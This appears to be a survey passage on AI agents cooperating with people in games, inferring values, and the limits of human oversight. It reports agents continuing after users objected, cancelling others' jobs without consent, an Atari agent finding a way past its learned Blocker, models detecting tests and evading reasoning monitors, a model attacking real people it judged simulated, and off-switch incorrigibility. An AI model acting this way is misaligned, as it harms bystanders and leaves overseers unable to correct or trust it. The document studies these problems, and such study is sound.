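Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built an Overcooked kitchen where players could make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Onion soup scored faster because the tomatoes were further away. When they trained an agent by Fictitious Co-Play, every partner in its training pool learned to make only onion soup. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent put onions in the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

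The researchers' own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a private reward:

R_w = Σₖ wₖ φₖ

where φₖ records whether event k has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and wₖ is how much this partner likes or dislikes it. The researchers drew the weights at random. They trained each partner to maximise its private reward alongside another agent that maximised the game score. Many of the resulting partners behaved alike, so the researchers kept those whose event counts differed most. Half of the final pool of 36 consisted of these partners, and the other half pursued the game score in varied ways. A new agent then trained with the whole pool.

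When paired with a program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278 points, while agents trained by three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23.

Sixty volunteers then played, with a separate group for each of five kitchens. They first explored freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, clearly preferring the new agent. They then played rounds in which they tried to score as highly as possible. In the tomato kitchen's scoring rounds, the new agent added the right ingredient to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average; the other agents never did this. It still spoiled such pots 0.21 times on average, compared with about 0.4 for the others. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the best of the other agents.

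Free play was a good choice, because people who are told to maximise a score may hide their preferences. But the agent's training reward was still the game score. It helped with tomato soup because a finished tomato soup earns points and a spoiled one doesn't. If a person wanted to keep one pot empty, the agent might learn to predict this and still have no reason to respect it. The method trains the agent to infer preferences, but not to adopt them as goals.

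Yu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed way of playing, some private reward would produce it. This makes the method flexible, but it also shows how little we can infer about people's values from play alone. A player who picks up only tomatoes may dislike onions, have misread the orders, or have noticed that their partner was already fetching onions.

### Robots that report what they have learned

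If the robot showed the person its current guess, the person could correct a wrong one directly. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this in a game where a person commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more tiles or collect gold. Only the person knows how much each of these four aims counts, as percentages that add up to 100.

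In each round, every scout proposes a move and explains it. The person accepts or rejects each proposal, which gives eight possible replies. The scouts interpret the reply literally, inferring that an accepted proposal probably fits the person's values better than a rejected one. They also interpret it pragmatically, inferring that the person probably chose it over the other seven because it would bring the scouts' estimate closer to the truth. The scouts then update the four percentages and move. They can propose only once a round, so the person can't steer them by rejecting everything until the right move comes up.

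BIGAI, an institute where some of the researchers worked, reports in *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) that the scouts matched the person's values as early as a quarter of the way through the game. People had an accurate picture of the scouts' values about halfway through. A person may therefore spend part of the game distrusting scouts that already have the right priorities. Yuan and colleagues also compared three kinds of explanation, and found that some helped people work with the scouts without making people feel better understood.

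Conditions here suited the pragmatic reading better than those in Milli and Dragan's grid. People knew that the scouts were learning, responded to specific proposals and got an explanation each time. The game also had only four aims, and the scouts knew all four. Someone who cared about something else, such as keeping one particular scout out of danger, could only have expressed it by accident when accepting or rejecting moves.

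Learning a person's values during play is more useful in some tasks than in others. In a user study, Bhat (2024, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*) found that adapting to a person's values in real time improved trust and perceived performance when the robot had no good initial estimate of them. In simulation, matching the person's values mattered for trust when the task was risky.

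### What a shared onion shows about a person's values

Yuan and colleagues could check the scouts' accuracy because they had assigned each player's percentages, so the check did not involve the players' own values. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure people's own willingness to give something up to help others.

The researchers, mostly from the University of Washington, recruited 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to share more. Each participant cooked in one half of a kitchen, without knowing that a program controlled the chef in the other half. The two chefs had separate scores. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef's were far away. The other chef called for help when passing a bridge between the two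 halves. The participant could help by leaving an onion on the bridge, but this took time away from making their own soups.

In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14 (F = 11.81, p < .001). Everyone then played a round on the harder side, where half of them received onions from the program. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, and the others' sharing didn't change significantly.

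The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each group from the recorded games. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in one's own pot. The function for Latino participants assigned more value than the other to an onion on the bridge or in the other chef's hands, and it also favoured sharing more in six rearranged kitchens.

They then applied the two functions to a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent using the function from Latino participants gave more often. However, the researchers had decided by hand that "the other agent has an onion" should count as "the other agent has the resource". They didn't ask the participants to make the same decision about money, so nobody knows whether the agent chose as they would have.

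A preference within a game is what someone tries to bring about under its rules. A value held outside the game should also guide the person's choices when the rules, the partner and the stakes change. By this standard, the study shows that two groups played differently, but it is only weak evidence that their values differ. The gap between the groups was significant only in the first round, and one minute of help from a stranger changed people's behaviour by about as much as that gap. Players who shared an onion lost points but no money, since pay didn't depend on soups. Oliveira and colleagues point out that money might have changed the result. They also mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

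A group's average also predicts any one person's behavior poorly. The reported F value implies that group membership explained about 4% of the variation in sharing. An assistant that assumed a user was generous because of their background would often be wrong, and would do better to watch that user play for a few minutes.

Even a careful observer may not know why someone shared. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write a player's reward as

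Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ · (average of the other players' r)

where rᵢ is what player i wants for themselves and λᵢ is their altruism. It is 0 for someone who is indifferent to others and negative for someone who wants to harm them. A person may pass onions because they care about the partner's score (a high λ) or because they enjoy passing onions (part of r). One way to tell is to give them a partner who has plenty of onions. The person who cares about the score will probably stop, and the one who enjoys passing will carry on.

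Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching players in several groups can separate self-interest from altruism, provided that the groups differ enough. For a two-player game, one extra player can be enough, because three people make three different pairs. In simulations that included an Overcooked kitchen, agents that had separated the motives could act at levels of altruism that nobody had demonstrated. When the motives weren't separated, agents meant to be altruistic could end up working against others. The proof assumes that a person is equally altruistic with everyone and that players know what each other want. People who shared twice as much after receiving help don't fit the first assumption very well.

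### Several people who want different things

An assistant that reads one person correctly can still harm someone else nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in simulated grids of 5 by 5 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes for the user. They measured the bystander's influence as

E = I(actions over the next three steps; position of everything afterwards)

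where I is mutual information, the amount that the bystander's actions reveal about what follows. As a one-step illustration, if a bystander picks among four moves at random and each leads to a different square, E is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that both leave the bystander in place, it falls to 1.5 bits. A frozen bystander has 0.

The table shows how many times in 100 random layouts each of two types of assistant left the bystander with less influence than an assistant acting at random would have. One type tried to maximise the user's influence, as in Du and colleagues' method, and the other inferred the user's goal and pursued it.

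| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's influence | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated these movements as noise that got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

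In some of the cases, the assistant fails to help the bystander rather than interfering with them. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because the user has no reason to go there. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander. The user and the bystander were both programs that planned a path and never learned. A real bystander would probably complain or stay away from the user.

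The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the influence of both people equally. In 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Inferring people's values more accurately can't remove this conflict, because somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the bystander.

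Giving everyone their own assistant doesn't solve the problem either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents, each serving one simulated user, with a single agent that served all the users. The users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings. In the computing budget setting with Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of agents that could message one another achieved 30%. When a group ordered food or booked a trip, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often.

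Teams often learned what people needed and still failed to help them. In the clinic, information about urgent patients sometimes arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Agents also differed in how they treated other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank them without consent about four to seven times per session, and Opus 5 agents never did.

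Clear instructions helped a great deal. After the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent had reached 84.3% without these instructions. In another setting, agents did much better once they knew the order in which a manager wanted work done. In both cases, someone outside the team supplied the rule for choosing between people, so the agents didn't have to infer it.

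No people took part in that study. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 240 people shared two roads with AI agents in 24 mixed groups. After a warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents tended to crowd onto one road, while people increasingly took the other. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. If those agents had been travelling on behalf of users, the users would have borne the delay, which the group's average time wouldn't have shown.

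## Whether a person can supervise agents that act faster than people

A driver can overrule a routing agent that has chosen the crowded road only if the driver notices before the turn and the agent accepts the correction. In experiments, people have blocked simple mistakes when researchers slowed the game down for them, but people miss many less obvious mistakes even with unlimited time. Teams of language-model agents now act more often than one person could check.

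### When it pays an agent to wait for a person

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent has reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot is considering an action, and only the person knows what that action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. As in other assistance games, the robot aims to do what is best for the person.

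Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A faultless overseer would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such an overseer is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

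Now suppose that the person decides wrongly with probability e and that waiting costs c. Each wrong decision loses 10 points, because the person either stops a good action or allows a bad one. Waiting then yields

6 − 10e − c

and it pays only while this exceeds 2. If the person is wrong 20% of the time and the delay costs 1 point, waiting yields 3, so the robot should wait. If the person is wrong 30% of the time and the delay costs 1.5 points, waiting yields 1.5, and the robot does better to act without asking.

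Whether the robot should wait also depends on its confidence. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, and the delay does no harm, then waiting helps only if e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 95% sure has no reason to wait for anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time. Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

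They also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best other choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π is the chance that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If someone presses the switch at random, π′ is 0 and waiting can't help. The first term also grows with the robot's uncertainty. But a designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use to anyone.

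### Delay, inattention and a changing scene

In a live world, an action may be out of date by the time a person approves it, whereas in the off-switch game nothing changes while the person decides. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a colour-matching game in which an agent chose the cyan swatch and then took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. By then the swatches had rotated, and the click would have hit an orange one if a separate program had not discarded it. A person's approval of the cyan swatch at the start would not have prevented the error.

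Waiting for a person's approval can also take so long that the action no longer works. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which teams of AI agents prepare for a flood or avalanche, mine blocks before they vanish, or fight a boss monster. The average time before failure becomes irreversible ranges from 25 to 44 seconds across tasks. The agents often failed because their own thinking took too long. A ten-second wait for approval would use up about a quarter to two fifths of the available time.

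An overseer can lower e by checking more carefully, but this takes longer and so raises c. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats how much to check, when to take over and when to hand control back as choices the person makes throughout a task. In a kitchen, the person also controls their own chef, so each look at the agent takes attention away from cooking. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found a similar effect when people supervised an agent on web pages designed to manipulate users. Fewer of the tricks worked on the agent when it was supervised, but supervising was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention.

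The person may also see less than the agent does. This is common in Minecraft, where each player sees only what is around them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the original off-switch game to such cases and finds that an agent can have reason to disable its off switch when the person knows less than it does. Giving the person more information can make the agent more likely to do this.

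### An agent with the wrong reward

These calculations assume that the robot correctly represents what it doesn't know. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

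The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person advises, and it has no reason to obey an order to shut down. The robot is uncertain about θ, but the mistake is in the formula, which it treats as certain. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. The person can never earn more than 2, so no strategy makes the game worth playing.

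Carey then considered a robot built to shut down whenever the person orders it. The person can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 points on average. But this stops working if the robot can reach the risky action by a route on which the shutdown button has no effect. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on removes its reason to resist, but any small gain from avoiding the button brings the problem back.

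The result is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, since people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward can make an agent meet all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction. It proposes giving the agent several rewards in strict order, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Designers could still specify those rewards wrongly. Even a robot with the right reward can leave a person unable to correct it if it misreads their moves, as the literal robot did in the block-stacking example.

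### Blocking an agent's mistakes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which one of the researchers watched every frame while agents learned to play three Atari games. When an agent chose an action that would lead to what the team had defined as a catastrophe, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent lost points. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level in *Road Runner*.

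The overseer watched for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they had time to react. The researchers then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to copy the overseer's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it.

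In *Road Runner*, an agent could die at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An earlier version of the Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the overseer's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth.

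The agent tried many actions, and training reinforced the ones that earned reward, including a way past the Blocker. It had no plan to evade supervision. Carey's robot that avoids its button is a thought experiment, but this agent found a similar gap through trial and error.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time such oversight needs:

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one situation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of situations the person has to watch for each catastrophe. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take about 110 days. For a harder Atari game, they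 estimated at least a year, and they concluded that their method would not scale to Minecraft.

The researchers also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in *Pong* is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to understand the game well to spot it.

More recent work gives software a larger share of the supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot training system in which a learned program decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency. This requires less of the person's attention, but the person now depends on the program to detect most problems.

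### A Minecraft run with 2,783 programs

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a much longer run in a much richer world. Four agents using Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 model finished the game by killing the Ender Dragon. Each agent acted by writing short programs, for example to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore nearby. Together they wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, about one every 35 seconds. This took roughly 24,000 calls to the model, about one every four seconds.

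The individual agents weren't especially fast. Half of the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. An overseer would have difficulty because four agents were working at once for more than a day. If a person needed two minutes to read each program and decide whether to allow it, checking them all would take about 93 hours, so three or four people would have to work without a break to keep up.

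An overseer who looked only at failures would still have had a great many to check. The players died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes, and programs ended in an error about as often (22% of them). Some deaths were deliberate. At one point, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes because leaving the area would reset a dragon that had got stuck. The researchers say the run had no safety incidents, so by their account an alarm at every death would have been false each time.

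The agents' chat was easier to follow, with one message about every seven minutes, but it wasn't always true. One agent's program posted a message reporting a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. Another agent burned to death carrying valuable items and, one second later, reported that it was returning with them. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

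The researchers could follow the run on a live dashboard and pause or end it, but they saw no reason to step in. A fifth agent, the Observer, compared the players' claims with the game's records and looked for cheating. It found none, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs by hand.

The run shows how much an overseer would have to check, but it doesn't show whether a person could have stopped a harmful action in time, because nobody needed to stop one. No person played, so nobody had to divide their attention between their own character and the agents. The programs could control only the agents' own characters, which made it safe to let nearly all the programs run unchecked. It was also a single run, and a team that had gone wrong might have been easier or harder to understand.

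Paying one person to watch the whole run would have cost about as much as the model. Faldor and colleagues put the four players' use of the model at about $520 at introductory prices. The observer would have cost about $530 at the hourly rate that Zhang and colleagues paid their Overcooked players. Most agents in use have worked under closer supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

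### Whether people notice an agent's errors

The most detailed recent measurements come from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks provided. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

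Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A live game allows few pauses like this. In the Minecraft run, the agents would have written eight or nine more programs in the extra five minutes.

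A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These groups are small, but the difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was. If the effect holds in longer sessions, an agent that works well for hours would leave its overseer poorly prepared for its next mistake.

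In the off-switch example, allowing a bad action and stopping a good one counted as the same kind of error, but they affect the agent's choice differently. Suppose the person allows 61% of bad actions, as these participants did, and never stops a good one. Waiting then yields 6 − 0.61 × 4, or about 3.6, so the agent should still wait if the delay reduces the payoff by less than about 1.6. If the person approves everything, waiting yields 2, the same as acting at once, so any loss from delay makes waiting worse. An agent can therefore have reason enough to stop asking an inattentive overseer, even one who never stops a good action.

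People can also contribute a great deal during live work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes teams in which one person and several AI agents ran experiments together. Excluding errors caught by whoever made them, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. These counts can't include errors nobody noticed.

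Noticing an error doesn't help if the agent carries on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported incidents, including 42 in which a person failed to stop or correct an agent. In 25, the agent continued or went further after the user objected. In the other 17, it continued after the user tried to intervene or interrupt.

None of these people were playing a game alongside the agent they supervised. A researcher could measure oversight under time pressure more directly by planting known errors in the green chef's behaviour, giving the person a key to stop the chef, and varying the chef's speed. The errors the person missed and the good actions the person stopped would give e at each speed. The soups lost while the chef waited would give c.

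### Reviewing a session afterwards

A person who can't check everything during play may learn enough afterwards to do better next time. Gu and colleagues' Minecraft replay tool adapts the after-action review, in which military teams go through a mission to find out what went wrong and why. The replay shows both players' views side by side and marks where the agent made a decision. A chatbot answers the person's questions using a log of events, without access to the video.

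If the agent kept chopping wood after the person had collected enough for the whole house, the person could ask which phase of its plan it was in and learn when it would move on. The answers may be wrong, however. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models gave clear but sometimes inaccurate explanations of what robots had done.

The researchers have proposed a test of the tool but have not yet reported one. Participants would build a house with the agent three times, with or without a review after each round. The researchers could introduce random faults into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether participants work out the cause.

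The programming study offers some indirect evidence. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Everyone got the same feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. Participants' confidence remained a poor guide to whether they had missed something.

### Agents that ask for help

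A person would not have to watch an agent all the time if it asked for help when it needed it. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested such an agent in Minecraft with ten experienced players. The agent asks for help only after more than three failures in a row. A language model then questions the person and turns the answers into a plan. For example, if the agent is wandering in search of stone, the person might tell it to dig down.

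On the hardest of the 15 tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with help. On medium tasks, help raised its success rate from 64% to 96%. The hard tasks took an average of 79 seconds of the person's time, compared with 310 seconds when people read the agent's raw log. The success rate with raw logs was also lower, at 68%, so better questions improved the advice as well as saving time.

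On one hard task, letting the agent fail three times instead of once before asking for help cut the person's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. When the agent was allowed more than three failures, the success rate fell sharply, because it often got into situations that it couldn't get out of.

This method helps when the agent is stuck. It wouldn't have caught the silent defects in the programming study, because an agent that appears to be succeeding has no failures to count. For the same reason, an agent that efficiently builds the wrong house would never ask. In the off-switch game, the agent should ask before taking a doubtful action, which requires it to recognise that the action is doubtful.

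### Slower and clearer action

Researchers have often made oversight easier by slowing play. Saunders and colleagues slowed the whole game, and Paleja and colleagues made the person and the agent move in step. In a simulation, either change gives the person time to think without letting the situation get worse. If only the agent slows down, the lava in Yi and colleagues' tasks keeps coming, and the extra time counts towards c. A game developer could slow the agent only before actions that are hard to undo, but would have to identify those actions in advance.

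Clearer displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and could take control of the browser at any time. Even so, ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed this, although the browser showed two.

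The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Checking faster is useful in a live game, but the extra confidence could lead people to stop checking too soon.

Software can watch every step without tiring, as the Observer did in the Minecraft run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests language models that supervise other models' work and can intervene at certain checkpoints. The best two prevented much more damage than they caused, but they also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint, so good supervision may be slow for software too. Another supervisor intervened in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. Every failing run came from one of the three weaker models, so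 a supervisor could have scored well by recognising their style without evaluating their actions.

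## Whether results from game worlds apply outside them

Nearly all the live experiments took place in games, where a mistake might lose a few points or destroy a wall that somebody can rebuild. Supporters of testing in games think an agent's behaviour there helps predict its behaviour elsewhere. Sceptics think games leave out most of what makes an AI system dangerous. The evidence so far suggests that bad behaviour in a game is worth taking seriously, but that good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how an agent will act elsewhere.

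### The tree house

In two early cases of people playing Minecraft with language models, the agent did roughly what the player literally asked. In one, a player asked for wood and the agent chopped down the player's wooden tree house. In the other, a player asked for help staying safe and the agent tried to wall them in.

These cases inspired a proposal for testing alignment, or whether an AI system reliably acts as people intend. Minecraft suits such a test because it has no single way to win. An agent can be excellent at collecting gold and still ruin the world for everyone else, whereas it is hard to say what a capable but badly aligned chess player would look like.

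Under the proposal, researchers would train an agent to play well using only goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold. They would leave out anything that teaches the agent what people care about, such as whether a waterfall is pretty. They would also apply the alignment method they want to test, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, without any Minecraft examples. People would then play with the agent to see whether the world was still fun. Ideally the agent would be far better than people at the game, perhaps controlling 1,000 characters at once, so that nobody could follow everything it did.

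This would be a harder test of value inference than the kitchen with tomato soup, because nobody would tell the agent that tree houses matter. In the kitchen, the researchers chose which events a partner might care about.

Critics have raised several problems with using Minecraft to test whether an agent is considerate of other players. Many Minecraft agents can call a command that collects wood without first locating or looking at it, so an agent might destroy a tree house that it never saw. To rule this out, researchers would need a record of what the agent had seen. Language models have also read a great deal about Minecraft, including how considerate players behave, so a model might pass the test only by remembering this. Supporters reply that failing despite this knowledge would be even more worrying. Knocking down somebody's tower can also be part of the fun in a game among friends,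 though an agent that a player has asked for help has less of an excuse.

The proposal includes no results. *Alignment MineTest*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a related project that uses Minetest, an open-source engine similar to Minecraft. The project focuses on corrigibility, which includes letting operators update an agent or shut it down. *Alignment MineTest* reports no findings either. When it was written, EleutherAI was still connecting the game to training software and training basic agents, and hoped to demonstrate failures of corrigibility later and find ways to prevent them.

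### Diamonds inside a boundary

*Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* describes an experiment in which Andrzejewski told a language-model agent to fill a marked part of a Minecraft world with diamond and change nothing outside it. The area measured 100 by 100 by 320 blocks, or 3.2 million in total. The agent typed game commands, and its main command could place up to 32,768 blocks at once, so the job needed at least 98 commands. At each step, the agent saw its goal and its last ten actions.

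At first, the agent tried many kinds of command. Some affected things outside the boundary, and the game crashed. Andrzejewski then told it to use only the command that fills a box with blocks. It placed diamond blocks, switched to diamond ore around the 14th action, and placed gold ore at the 22nd. Over the next 20 actions, it moved on to building a castle out of gold, glass and other materials.

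Andrzejewski calls this goal drift. He suspects that one odd choice stays in the agent's record of recent actions and makes further odd choices more likely. If so, the errors compound much as they do for copied players in the kitchen.

None of the five early attempts succeeded. Andrzejewski then added a second language model, with no memory of the run, which checked the agent's actions from time to time and repeated the goal if the agent had strayed. All five later attempts succeeded. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = .008 by Fisher's exact test), but five successes out of five are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. He had also revised the agent's instructions along the way, so the second model may not explain all of the improvement. Human players could send the agent messages, but the agent had moved on before they could identify a problem.

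Critics of such tests say a boundary is just another rule of the game, like the ghosts in *Pac-Man*. A short program could reject any command with coordinates outside the area, although it might miss commands that don't name a location. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could follow an explicit rule through a long task, not whether it would guess that a player was fond of a tree house. The models used, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

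### What games leave out

Sceptics argue that games give an agent little reason to behave badly. Partners in Overcooked share a score, so an agent gains nothing by lying to its partner, and even 1,000 honest rounds would be very weak evidence about an agent that could gain from a lie. In competitive games, lying may help an agent win, but the rules often allow bluffing, so an agent that deceives an opponent may simply be playing well. To learn much about honesty, researchers would need a game that rewards lying even though the human player has clearly forbidden it.

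Another objection is that a capable model may detect that it is in a game or a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading software that monitors its reasoning.

Tests can miss misbehaviour if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs. They would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 29 if the model never recognised a test. Minecraft is very easy to recognise. If a model recognises it every time and behaves well whenever it knows it is in a game, no number of Minecraft sessions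 will reveal the problem.

A model that knows it is in a game could also behave worse than it would elsewhere, because it might treat the people it meets as characters. Researchers can't tell from the game alone which effect is larger.

### When a model treated real people as part of a test

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real, uninvolved people. Its reasoning wrongly described them as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the worst of these actions, an attempted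 attack on a software project, caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that attack in a simulation without internet access. They started from the point where the model was about to act and edited the summary of earlier work that it reads when it resumes a long task, adding evidence that its target was a real, unrelated person.

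With about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of its improvement may have come from suspecting that somebody was testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its results.

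These last two cases support the sceptics, since good behaviour in a simulation may only show that the model recognised the simulation. But the original incident suggests that bad behaviour in a simulation still matters. The model had decided, on poor grounds, that real people were simulated, and a model that makes this mistake may treat real people as it treats simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

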